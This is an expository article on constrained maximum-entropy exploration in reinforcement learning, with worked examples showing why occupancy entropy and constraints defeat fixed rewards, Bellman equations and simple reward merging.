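# Maximum-Entropy Exploration under Safety, Resource and Imitation Constraints in Reinforcement Learning

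## What is an agent doing when it explores within limits?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trying actions in an environment and observing what follows. Usually, better outcomes earn a higher numerical reward, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as possible. In maximum-entropy exploration, the agent has no reward and instead tries to spread its visits as evenly as it can over the situations it can reach and the actions it can take there. Constrained maximum-entropy exploration adds limits, so the agent may also have to avoid dangerous places, keep within an energy budget, or behave much like an expert its designers trust.

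### States, actions and the Bellman equation

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ next. "Markov" means, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* states, that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of each action in each state. Such a policy is called stationary because these probabilities don't depend on the time step or on earlier states and actions.

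The base-field example is an MDP small enough to work through by hand. A robot has two states, a base and a field. At the base it can wait or go to the field. It goes with probability $q$ and waits with probability $1-q$. In the field it has two actions, and both lead back to the base.

Suppose for a moment that there is a reward: 1 for either field action and 0 for anything at the base. Because the robot runs forever, the sum of its rewards could be infinite, so the standard remedy is to multiply a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) offers a second reading of the same number: at every step the agent has a chance $1-\gamma$ of dropping permanently into a "death" state that pays nothing. The value $V^\pi(s)$ of a state is the expected discounted sum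 of rewards from that state onwards, and it obeys the Bellman equation,

$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V^\pi(s')\Big].$$

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over what might happen. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a robot that always goes ($q=1$), the field is worth $1+0.9\,V(\text{base})$ and the base is worth $0.9\,V(\text{field})$. Solving these two equations gives about 5.26 for the field and 4.74 for the base. Replacing the average over actions with a maximum turns the recursion into an equation for the best possible policy. Dynamic programming is the family of methods that solve such equations, and they all need the reward of each state-action pair to be fixed before the calculation starts.

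### Counting visits

An exploring agent has no such table of rewards. What matters is where it spends its time, and the occupancy measure $\lambda$ records exactly that: for each state-action pair, the share of time the policy spends on it. There are several ways to define "share of time". Write $p_t(s,a)$ for the probability that at step $t$ the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. The long-run average is the most literal,

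$$\lambda(s,a)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{p_0(s,a)+p_1(s,a)+\dots+p_{T-1}(s,a)}{T},$$

while the discounted version gives early steps more weight,

$$\lambda(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\big[p_0(s,a)+\gamma\,p_1(s,a)+\gamma^2\,p_2(s,a)+\dots\big].$$

*SEMDICE* (Lee, Sun and Abbeel, 2025) treats the first as the $\gamma=1$ case of the second. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the discounted shares add up to one. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues, 2026) 
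describes each share as the probability of finding the agent in that place after a random number of steps, drawn from a geometric distribution with mean $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$ the mean is nine steps, so a place that takes fifty steps to reach has a very small share.

For agents that run in episodes of fixed length, there are two conventions for measuring the entropy of their visits, and they can give very different results. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi et al., 2022) pools the steps and uses the expected share of an episode that the agent spends in each state. *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny et al., 2023) keeps a separate distribution for each step and adds up their entropies. For example, suppose a robot starts at the base, always goes, and always picks the first field action. Over an episode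 of even length, its time divides equally between two state-action pairs, so the pooled distribution has positive entropy. But the robot's state and action at each step are certain, so every per-step distribution has zero entropy.

All of these are expectations, and a single run may look quite different. If an agent tosses a coin at the start of each run and then stays in either the left or the right half of a building, its occupancy measure covers both halves evenly, although no single run does. The difference doesn't matter for ordinary rewards, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. But Mutti and colleagues prove that for objectives like entropy, a policy that is optimal for the expected distribution can do noticeably worse when it gets only a few episodes.

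The base-field example uses long-run averages, which are easy to derive here. Write $b$ for the share of time at the base and $f$ for the share in the field. The robot is in the field only on the step after it chose to go, so $f=qb$, and since $b+f=1$ it follows that $b=1/(1+q)$ and $f=q/(1+q)$. Splitting the base's share between its two actions gives

$$\lambda(\text{wait})=\frac{1-q}{1+q},\qquad \lambda(\text{go})=\frac{q}{1+q}.$$

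If the robot picks the two field actions equally often, each gets half of $q/(1+q)$. The four numbers add up to one. The starting state doesn't matter, because every policy leads back to the base.

### From visits to policies and back

Occupancy measures are useful because the expected return of a policy is a simple function of them:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,\lambda(s,a).$$

This is the inner product of two lists of numbers, the rewards and the shares of time. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues prove the formula in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (2021) for both the average case and the discounted case, where $J$ is the discounted sum multiplied by $1-\gamma$. It agrees with the earlier calculation. A robot that starts at the base and always goes is in the field at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, so its discounted share of time there is $0.1\times(0.9+0.9^3+0.9^5+\dots)$, about 0.474. This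 is a tenth of 4.74, the value the Bellman equation gave for the base.

Not every list of shares is achievable, since an agent cannot leave a place more often than it arrives. In the long-run average case the flow equations express this,

$$\sum_a\lambda(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}P(s|s',a')\,\lambda(s',a')\quad\text{for every state } s,$$

together with the requirements that no share is negative and that they sum to one. In the discounted case the right-hand side becomes $(1-\gamma)\mu_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s|s',a')\lambda(s',a')$, where $\mu_0$ is the distribution of the starting state. The derivation takes one line: the first term counts the visit at time zero, and every later visit to $s$ comes from some pair one step earlier, at the price of one more factor of $\gamma$.

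These conditions are all linear, so the measures that satisfy them form a polytope, a flat-sided convex shape like a polygon but usually in many more dimensions. For the robot, the flow equations reduce to a single condition: the share for going must equal the sum of the two field shares. The measures that satisfy it form a triangle. One corner corresponds to the policy that always waits, and the other two to the policies that always go and then always choose the same field action. Any measure inside the triangle requires a policy that chooses some actions at random.

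It is also possible to travel in the other direction, from a point in the polytope to a policy that produces it, by dividing each share by its state's total:

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{\lambda(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\lambda(s,a')}.$$

Where the total is zero, the agent never visits the state, so any choice works. The blog essay *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a short proof for the discounted case that covers even policies that remember their whole history. It builds a stationary policy from the original policy's occupancy measure, using the division above. Both policies' state visits satisfy the flow equations with the new policy's transition probabilities. Since $\gamma<1$, those equations have exactly one solution, so the two policies' state visits are the same. Memory therefore gives no advantage for any objective that depends only on the occupancy measure.

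Mixing measures is different from mixing policies. If the field actions are equally likely, the measure halfway between "always wait" and "always go" in the triangle gives 1/2 to waiting, 1/4 to going and 1/8 to each field action. Dividing the weight on going by the combined weight on waiting and going gives $q=(1/4)/(3/4)=1/3$. Averaging the two policies would have given $q=1/2$ and different visit frequencies.

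### Entropy and the problem itself

The measure of evenness is Shannon entropy,

$$H(\lambda)=-\sum_{s,a}\lambda(s,a)\ln\lambda(s,a),$$

with $0\ln 0$ taken as zero. It is zero when all the time goes to one pair, and with $n$ pairs it can reach at most $\ln n$, when all the shares are equal. This occupancy entropy concerns where the agent ends up over time, and so differs from action entropy, the randomness of a policy's choice within one state. For the robot, the numbers run as follows.

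| $q$ | wait | go | each field action | $H(\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1.213 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1.330 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1.040 |

The entropy cannot reach its ceiling of $\ln 4\approx1.386$, because that would require four equal shares. Going would then get 1/4 and the field actions 1/2 between them, but the flow equations require these two amounts to be equal. The best policy also depends on whether the entropy covers states alone or states and actions together. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018), which introduced this form of reward-free exploration, uses the entropy over states alone as its leading example. To maximize that entropy, the robot should always go, since it then divides its time equally between base and field. Always going is a poor choice once actions count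 too, because the robot never waits.

With limits added, the problem has the form that Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) study in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*:

$$\max_{\lambda}\; H(\lambda)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R(\lambda)\le 0,$$

where $\lambda$ ranges over the polytope and $R$ is a convex function. Convexity means that a mixture of two permitted measures is itself permitted, so the limits carve a convex piece out of the polytope. $R$ might be a running cost minus a budget, or the distance from an expert's occupancy measure minus a tolerance. For the robot, a rule that it may spend at most a quarter of its time in the field reads $R(\lambda)=q/(1+q)-1/4\le0$, which allows any $q$ up to 1/3.

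### Why explore without a reward?

The main purpose is to prepare the agent for tasks that nobody has specified yet. Lee and colleagues compare this to pretraining vision and language models. The agent trains for a long time without a reward, and its designers later adapt the resulting policy to particular tasks with much less data. Even coverage helps most when rewards are sparse, meaning the agent receives no reward until it reaches a goal. An agent that lingers near its starting point may never find the goal, while one that divides its time equally among 1,000 states visits each of them, including the goal, once every 1,000 steps on average.

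Treating all states alike is a sensible hedge when the coming tasks are unknown, though a designer who knew something about them could do better. What counts as even coverage also depends on how the agent represents its surroundings. A system that learns its own representation from camera images, like that of Pratticò and colleagues, spreads visits evenly over the learned features, which need not match the floor plan. In simple navigation tasks with sparse rewards, their method still gave more uniform coverage and better starting points for later learning than standard reward-free methods. They also warn that an agent can discover many states during training yet finish with a policy that stays in a small region.

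### A safe result and a safe process

Limits can likewise apply to the final policy or to behaviour during training. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) describes a Mars rover that must collect samples without knowing which ground is safe. A guarantee that the rover's final policy avoids cliffs is of little use if the rover drives off one during training. Yet most theoretical results in constrained reinforcement learning concern the final policy, according to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025).

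Some guarantees are weaker still and cover only the average over all the policies that training produced. Suppose training alternates between a policy that always waits and one that always goes. On average, the robot spends a quarter of its time in the field, which is within the limit. But the policy that always goes spends half its time there, and the designers may deploy that one.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, set a much stricter requirement that the policy in every training episode keep its expected cost within the budget. An individual episode can still exceed the budget by chance, and Murali and colleagues require the agent to be in a safe state at every step, with high probability. A limit on the occupancy measure can express this requirement only if the permitted share of time in unsafe states is zero, since any positive allowance permits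 some visits. Safety from the first step also requires prior knowledge. The rover cannot certify any ground as safe before it has measurements, so Murali and colleagues assume that it starts within a set of states already known to be safe.

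## Why is the entropy of visits not a sum of rewards?

Even without constraints, occupancy entropy fits the Bellman equation poorly because the rewards that would produce it change with the policy.

### A reward that moves with the policy

Expected return is the sum of $r(s,a)\,\lambda(s,a)$ over all state-action pairs, and entropy is the sum of $-\lambda(s,a)\ln\lambda(s,a)$. Matching the two sums term by term leaves one choice of reward:

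$$r(s,a)=-\ln\lambda(s,a).$$

A pair then has a higher reward the less often the agent visits it. For the robot with $q=1/2$, waiting and going each take a third of the time, so each has a reward of $\ln 3\approx1.099$, and each field action has a reward of $\ln 6\approx1.792$. If the robot always goes instead, the reward for each field action drops to $\ln 4\approx1.386$, although the field and the robot's behaviour there are unchanged, and the reward for waiting becomes infinite. A Bellman equation treats the rewards as fixed when the robot decides at the base, but here the decision changes them.

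For the robot, no other fixed reward table adds up to the entropy either. A robot that always goes and always picks the same field action has entropy $\ln 2\approx0.693$, whichever field action it picks. The policy that always goes and picks the two field actions equally often has an occupancy measure halfway between those two, so a fixed table that matched both of their entropies would also give this policy 0.693, but its entropy is 1.040. The same thing happens in any environment where two policies have different occupancy measures. Entropy is strictly concave, which means that a mixture of two different measures has more entropy than the average of their entropies, while a fixed reward table gives the mixture exactly the average of their returns.

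The agent can still evaluate a single policy. It can compute that policy's $\lambda$, fix the reward at $-\ln\lambda$ and recover the correct entropy from an ordinary Bellman equation. Problems arise when it uses this fixed reward to search for a better policy.

Wolf and colleagues conclude that entropy maximization lacks additive structure, so Bellman-equation methods don't apply. This is right for Bellman equations with a fixed reward, but a little too strong for value-like recursions in general. In *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, Adamczyk, Kamoski and colleagues (2026) derive the reward from the visit distribution and compute the policy with iterative updates similar to those of a value-based method. They prove that the updates converge under standard assumptions. In deterministic grid worlds, their algorithm explored about as well as methods that estimate visit frequencies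 from repeated trial runs.

### The part that behaves like a sum

Some of the entropy does fit a recursion. Write $d(s)$ for the total share of time in state $s$, so that $\lambda(s,a)=d(s)\,\pi(a|s)$. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and the entropy splits accordingly:

$$H(\lambda)=\underbrace{-\sum_s d(s)\ln d(s)}_{\text{state entropy}}\;+\;\underbrace{\sum_s d(s)\Big[-\sum_a\pi(a|s)\ln\pi(a|s)\Big]}_{\text{average action entropy}}.$$

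Average action entropy is the average reward the agent collects if each step gives a reward of $-\ln\pi(a|s)$. This reward isn't fixed, since it depends on the policy, but it depends only on what the policy does in the current state. Once the agent knows the values of the possible next states, it can therefore choose the action probabilities in each state separately. This doesn't work for state entropy, because $d(s)$ depends on the agent's choices in every state.

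Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, built a widely used control algorithm on this fact. Their objective is the ordinary reward plus a weight, called the temperature, times the action entropy at each step. With the temperature set to 1, the value of a state under a given policy is

$$V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\big[Q(s,a)-\ln\pi(a|s)\big],$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This is a "soft" Bellman equation. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that applying it repeatedly converges to the policy's true soft value. They also show that alternating this step with an update of the policy, which moves each action's probability towards a multiple of $e^{Q(s,a)}$, finds the best policy when the agent can store a value for every state-action pair. The full algorithm replaces these tables with neural networks and carries out both steps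 only approximately.

At the optimum the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation gives way to a smooth version of it,

$$V(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad \pi(a|s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}.$$

For long-run averages there is no discount, and the equation instead subtracts the average payoff per step, $g$, so that values stay finite. The robot has no external reward, so its equations are

$$V(\text{field})=\ln\big(2e^{V(\text{base})-g}\big),\qquad V(\text{base})=\ln\big(e^{V(\text{base})-g}+e^{V(\text{field})-g}\big).$$

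Only differences between values matter, so we can set $V(\text{base})=0$. The solution is then $g=\ln 2$ and $V(\text{field})=0$, which gives $q=1/2$. This is expected because the robot has two actions in each state, and choosing each with equal probability is the most random choice.

Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, compare the two kinds of entropy by adding each in turn to the average-reward problem and deriving the dual, an equivalent problem whose unknowns are the state values. With average action entropy, the dual consists of soft Bellman equations, one for each state. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes the same correspondence with discounting. With the entropy of the whole occupancy measure, Neu and colleagues obtain a single function to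 minimize, the logarithm of one sum over all state-action pairs. That problem is still convex and solvable, but it no longer splits into a separate equation for each state.

### Random actions are not even coverage

The two entropies can favour very different behaviour. Tiapkin and colleagues study the entropy of an agent's path through an episode, which is the action entropy plus the entropy of the environment's transitions. Like action entropy, it has a soft Bellman equation. They prove that if the transitions are deterministic, the policy with the highest path entropy chooses actions uniformly at random in every state.

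Such a policy may cover very little. Suppose an agent moves on a ladder with ten rungs above the floor. From each place it can climb one rung or drop to the floor, except that both actions lead to the floor from the top rung. An agent that tosses a fair coin at each step has the highest action entropy, but it spends half its time on the floor and reaches the top rung about once in 2,000 steps. An agent that always climbs has no action entropy and spends equal time in all eleven places. Its occupancy entropy is $\ln 11\approx2.40$, against about 2.08 for the coin-tosser.

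*Imitation with Neural Density Models* (Kim, Jindal and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must make a long series of purposeful decisions to unlock new levels. Maximizing action entropy there yields uniformly random play, which is very unlikely to get past the early levels. "Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning" usually refers to the action-entropy objective, so an algorithm with that label doesn't necessarily explore evenly.

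### The robot's best policy

In the base-field example the disagreement is milder, and the exact answer is easy to find. The two field actions should be equally likely, since any imbalance lowers the entropy without changing anything else. Let $x$ be the share of time the robot spends on going. The flow equations then give each field action $x/2$ and leave $1-2x$ for waiting, so

$$H=-(1-2x)\ln(1-2x)-x\ln x-x\ln\frac{x}{2}.$$

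The derivative is $2\ln(1-2x)-\ln(x^2/2)$. It is zero when $1-2x=x/\sqrt2$, which gives $x\approx0.369$. Since $q=x/(1-x)$, the best probability of going is $q=2-\sqrt2\approx0.586$.

| $q$ | State entropy | Average action entropy | Occupancy entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.637 | 0.693 | 1.330 |
| $2-\sqrt2$ | 0.659 | 0.684 | 1.342 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.347 | 1.040 |

(Each figure is rounded separately.) Average action entropy peaks at $q=1/2$ and state entropy at $q=1$. Action entropy is almost flat near its peak, so the robot can go slightly more than half the time and divide its time more evenly between base and field while losing very little randomness. Beyond $q=0.586$, the loss of randomness outweighs the gain in evenness.

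The single sum of Neu and colleagues gives the same answer. If the base has value 0 and the field has value $v$, the function to minimize is $\ln(1+e^{v}+2e^{-v})$, with one term for waiting, one for going and two equal terms for the field actions. The minimum is at $e^v=\sqrt2$, where the function equals the maximum entropy, $\ln(1+2\sqrt2)\approx1.342$. Each state-action pair's term at the minimum, divided by the sum inside the logarithm, is that pair's optimal share of time.

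### Freezing the reward at the optimum

Suppose the agent receives this solution only as a table of rewards. The optimal shares $\lambda$ are about 0.261 for waiting, 0.369 for going and 0.185 for each field action, so the frozen rewards $-\ln\lambda$ are 1.342, 0.996 and 1.689. These rewards are not enough for an ordinary Bellman solver to recover the best policy.

These rewards can't determine how often the robot should wait or go. Always waiting earns 1.342 per step. Always going earns 0.996 and 1.689 on alternate steps, which also averages 1.342. Every mixture of the two has the same average, so any $q$ satisfies the Bellman equation. A typical solver breaks ties by returning one action for each state. Its policy will either wait forever, with an actual entropy of 0, or always go and always take the same field action, with an entropy of 0.693.

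The same tie occurs whenever the best occupancy measure gives every state-action pair a positive share. At such a maximum, a small step in any permitted direction leaves the entropy unchanged to first order. The slope of the entropy with respect to one pair's share is $-\ln\lambda(s,a)-1$, which is the frozen reward minus a constant, so all policies must have the same return under the reward frozen there. The condition normally holds for entropy because the reward for a pair grows without bound as its share shrinks to zero, so the best measure gives a positive share to every pair that can have one.

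Freezing the reward at a different $q$ breaks the tie, but it doesn't lead the solver to 0.586. With the rewards from $q=1/2$, always going averages about 1.445 and always waiting 1.099, so the solver jumps from 0.5 to 1. Practical methods use frozen rewards like these, but they have to update them as the policy changes and control how far the policy moves.

### Why no fixed reward has the same optimum

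A designer only needs a reward that has the same best policies as the entropy, not one that equals it. Lemma 1 of Zahavy and colleagues shows that even this can be impossible. For some environments and some convex functions $f$ of the occupancy measure, no fixed reward $r$ gives the highest expected reward to exactly the measures that minimize $f$.

Their proof uses the fact that, for any fixed reward, at least one optimal policy is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. The geometry of the polytope makes this plausible, because expected reward is linear in $\lambda$, a linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner, and the corners come from deterministic policies. But for some choices of $f$, such as negative entropy, no deterministic policy is optimal. The robot example confirms this, since its deterministic policies have entropies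 of 0 and 0.693, all well below 1.342. Therefore, no reward can have the same set of optimal policies as the entropy objective.

The lemma is about the whole set of optima. No reward here makes only the right policy optimal, though it is easy to find one that includes that policy among its optima. The frozen table does, and so does a table of zeros, under which every policy is optimal.

The lemma also does not apply to every entropy objective in every environment. If the robot cares only about state entropy, it should always go, and a reward of 1 for either field action makes exactly those policies optimal. State entropy is still not a sum of rewards in this case, but a deterministic policy happens to maximize it. The designer also had to know which policies were optimal before writing down the reward. Zahavy and colleagues get around the lemma by generating a sequence of rewards instead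 of using a single fixed one, and they show that the average of the resulting occupancy measures approaches the optimum.

### One run or the average of many

Memory gives a policy no advantage as long as the entropy is that of the expected occupancy measure. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, object that many agents get only one run, or a few, and that the entropy of interest is then the entropy of those actual visits. If $\hat\lambda$ denotes the shares of time in a single run, the two objectives are

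$$H\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat\lambda]\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[H(\hat\lambda)\big].$$

The expected-occupancy objective is computed by averaging the visit distributions across runs and then taking the entropy, whereas the single-run objective is the average of the entropies of individual runs. Because entropy is concave, the single-run value is never higher, and it is lower whenever the runs differ in how they divide their time.

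In a single five-step run starting at the base, the robot's most even option is to go twice and take every other action once, which gives an entropy of about 1.332. A robot that remembers what it has done can achieve this every time by waiting, going, taking one field action, going again and taking the other. The stationary policy with $q=2-\sqrt2$, which is the best one for long-run averages, produces such a run only about 21 percent of the time. It keeps choosing at random because its choices can't depend on whether the robot has already waited.

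Mutti and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that starts between two rooms and has just enough steps to explore both. A stationary policy has to choose a room at random each time it stands in the middle. If it chooses each room with equal probability, it visits the same room twice in half of all runs. An agent with memory explores one room and then the other.

They prove that some deterministic policy with memory is always optimal for the single-run objective. Markov policies, which depend only on the current state and possibly the time step, do strictly worse in any situation where the best Markov policy has to choose at random. The randomness substitutes for the missing history. In the two examples above, knowing the time step would work as well as remembering the history, since the robot could follow a timetable and the other agent could switch rooms halfway through. Memory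 works better than knowing the time step when the environment is random. If the robot's attempts to leave the base sometimes failed, a timetable would soon no longer match where it had been.

The single-run objective becomes a sum of rewards if the state is the entire history so far and the only reward is the entropy of the completed run, given at the last step. The Bellman equation then applies, and dynamic programming solves the problem. This does not work for the expected-occupancy objective, because the entropy of an average over runs is not a property of any one run and so cannot be given as a final reward. Even for the single-run objective, the method can take a lot of computation, since with 10 states and 20 steps there may be $10^{20}$ histories to consider. Mutti and colleagues prove that finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method for all cases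 is known.

How much an agent loses by optimizing the expected objective depends on the number of runs. For convex objectives in general, Mutti and colleagues bound this loss by a quantity inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so a hundred times as many runs makes the bound ten times smaller. The bound assumes that the objective's slope is limited, so it applies to entropy only after some smoothing, because entropy's slope is infinite where a share is zero. The distinction also fades for a robot that runs for a very long time, since with $q=2-\sqrt2$ the shares in almost any single long run settle at the expected ones. It matters most for short, costly deployments. The constrained problem of Wolf and colleagues uses the expected measure, so even an exact solution to it may give poor coverage in a single short run.

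The experiments in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity* are small, as the hardness result would suggest. In a three-state version of the two rooms, with runs of nine steps, the policy with memory followed an ideal path every time, while the best stationary policy often went back the way it had come. In River Swim, a standard test in which the agent struggles to reach the far state, both policies reached it equally well, but only the one with memory then evened out its visits to the earlier states. Remembering just the last two states removes the whole loss in the three-state environment, but in River Swim any memory shorter than the full run leaves some of it.

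## Why does dynamic programming fail once there are constraints?

Constraints cause difficulties even when the objective is an ordinary sum of rewards. The simplest example is the constrained MDP, which has one reward to maximize and one or more costs to keep within limits. Both the reward and the costs are expected sums of fixed amounts per state-action pair. Each sum has its own Bellman equation, so the agent can easily evaluate the reward and costs of any given policy, but finding the best policy within the limits is hard.

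Dynamic programming relies on Bellman's principle of optimality: whatever has happened so far, the rest of an optimal plan must be optimal for the state the agent has reached. This lets the agent solve the problem one state at a time. Without constraints, dynamic programming always finds a single deterministic policy that is best from every starting state, but with constraints there may be no such policy.

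### A limit shared between starting points

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* demonstrates this with two states, left and right. On the left, the agent can stay or cross to the right, where it then remains. The agent maximizes one reward and must keep the expected total of a second reward at 0 or above.

| Move | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the left | 0 | 0 |
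| Cross to the right | 1 | −1 |
| Remain on the right | 1 | 1 |

The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts. Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability $\beta$, and when there it stays with probability $p$. The two expected totals are

$$V_0=1-\beta p,\qquad V_1=1-2\beta+\beta p.$$

The first total falls as $p$ rises, so the agent should stay as rarely as the limit permits. If $\beta$ is at most 1/2, it can always cross. If $\beta$ is larger, setting $V_1=0$ gives the best chance of staying,

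$$p^*=\frac{2\beta-1}{\beta}.$$

For $\beta=0.75$ this is 2/3. A quarter of all runs start on the right and gain 1 unit of the second reward, for an average surplus of 0.25. That surplus offsets crossing in another quarter of all runs, or a third of those that start on the left.

A deterministic policy cannot use the surplus. Always crossing breaks the limit, so the agent has to stay every time and earns only $1-\beta$.

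| $\beta$ | Best chance of staying | Best total | Best deterministic total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

For every $\beta$ between 1/2 and 1, the best deterministic policy earns half the reward of the best random policy. When $\beta$ is just above 1/2, the best random policy earns almost 1 and the best deterministic one about 0.5. This difference is close to the whole gap between the best and worst policies of any kind.

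The best policy therefore has to be random, and it changes with the starting distribution. A method that works state by state can't handle either property. An agent that is certain to start on the left has no surplus to use and must stay, while an agent on the right has no decision to make. A solver that enforced the limit separately in each state would so return "always stay" and lose half the reward for every $\beta$ between 1/2 and 1.

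The example uses a discount factor of zero only to keep the arithmetic short. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, repeat the calculation with a discount factor of 1/4. If the agent starts on the left with probability 7/9, the only optimal policy chooses between the two actions there with equal probability. At discount factors of 1/2 and above, the later rewards on the right make up for the loss from crossing, so the limit no longer matters unless the loss is made larger.

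### The right price does not give the right policy

Merging the two rewards into one does not solve the problem. Suppose the designer picks a weight $\lambda\ge0$ for the second reward and gives the agent $r_0+\lambda r_1$. Staying on the left is then worth 0 and crossing is worth $1-\lambda$, so the agent always crosses if $\lambda<1$ and always stays if $\lambda>1$. At $\lambda=1$ the two actions tie and every $p$ is optimal, so no choice of $\lambda$ singles out the 1/3 or the 2/3 that the agent needs.

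A price of 1 is nevertheless the correct one. For any $\lambda$, the best merged total is an upper bound on what the agent can earn within the limit, because a permitted policy has $V_1\ge0$ and the extra term can only help it. The bound is

$$\beta\max(0,\,1-\lambda)+(1-\beta)(1+\lambda).$$

For $\beta$ above 1/2 it is lowest at $\lambda=1$, where it equals $2(1-\beta)$. With $\beta=0.75$ that is 0.5, the best total in the table. The optimal multiplier therefore gives the best attainable reward but not the policy that attains it.

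*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that a constrained problem can be solved by merging the constraint into the reward with the right multiplier. For any fixed reward, some deterministic policy is optimal. If every optimal policy of the constrained problem is random, the merged reward must therefore have other optimal policies that do not solve the constrained problem. The essay compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy breaks even on average, but any strategy except the even mixture loses once the opponent adapts. Algorithms that keep adjusting the multiplier during training rely on this kind of adaptation.

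The tie comes from how a constraint cuts the polytope of occupancy measures. The cut can create new corners along the polytope's old edges. When the best permitted measure is one of these new corners, the merged reward at the optimal multiplier is the same everywhere on the old edge containing it, including the two ends, which correspond to deterministic policies.

The same picture explains why constraints alone require little randomness. As the essay notes, a problem with $n$ limits always has an optimal stationary policy that randomizes in at most $n$ states, whereas maximizing occupancy entropy usually requires randomizing in every state with a real choice. A policy with memory can randomize even less. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) describes optimal policies for which the number of constraints caps the amount of randomization along any run, whereas a stationary policy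 may have to randomize every time it returns to the same state.

Merging also fails for the base-field robot. If the robot earns a reward of 1 for each step in the field and may spend at most a quarter of its time there, it should go with probability 1/3. But the merged reward for a step in the field is $1-\lambda$, so the robot always goes if $\lambda<1$, always waits if $\lambda>1$, and is indifferent if $\lambda=1$. The robot's long-run shares of time don't depend on where it starts, so merging can fail even when the same policy is best from every start.

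The constrained problem ranks permitted policies by the reward to maximize, and it ranks forbidden policies below them by how badly they miss the threshold on the other reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves the broader result that no single reward can rank all policies this way, unless the threshold is trivial or the two rewards already rank all policies alike. In the left-right example with $\beta=0.75$, policies improve as $p$ falls from 1 to 2/3, and those with smaller $p$ rank below every permitted policy. Under a single reward, the total is a straight line in $p$, so it cannot peak at 2/3.

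This is a stricter test than having the right optimum. Skalse and Abate justify it by noting that learning algorithms rarely find the exact optimum in complex environments, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

### A decision that changes on arrival

In the left-right example, chance fixes the starting point before the agent acts. Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) gives a harder case, in which an agent follows the best plan and reaches a state where that plan no longer looks best. Chong, Miller and Adaska analyse his example in detail in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011).

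The agent starts at state $x$. With probability 1/2 it moves to chain 1, and otherwise it moves to state $y$. At $y$ it chooses action $a$, which leads to chain 2, or action $b$, which leads to chain 3. Each chain is a group of states that the agent can never leave, and each contains some bad states. The expected long-run share of time in bad states must not exceed 0.125.

| Chain | How the agent gets there | Share of time in bad states | Reward per step |
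|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By chance | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | Action $a$ | 0.05 | 10 |
| 3 | Action $b$ | 0.1 | 20 |

If the agent starts at $x$, planning to choose $a$ at $y$ gives an expected share of bad time of $0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.05=0.125$, which just meets the limit. Choosing $b$ there gives 0.15, and even a small chance of choosing $b$ exceeds the limit, so the agent has to plan on $a$. But an agent that starts at $y$ can choose $b$, which earns twice the reward, because its expected share of bad time is then only 0.1. The best action at $y$ therefore depends on where the agent started, which contradicts Bellman's principle.

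A solver that applied the limit afresh in each state would choose $b$ at $y$ and break the limit for every agent that starts at $x$. Misra, Wisniewski and Kallesøe (2023), in *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning for safety-constrained Markov decision process*, warn that naive dynamic programming may be too conservative in problems like this one. It is too conservative in the left-right example, but here it is too permissive.

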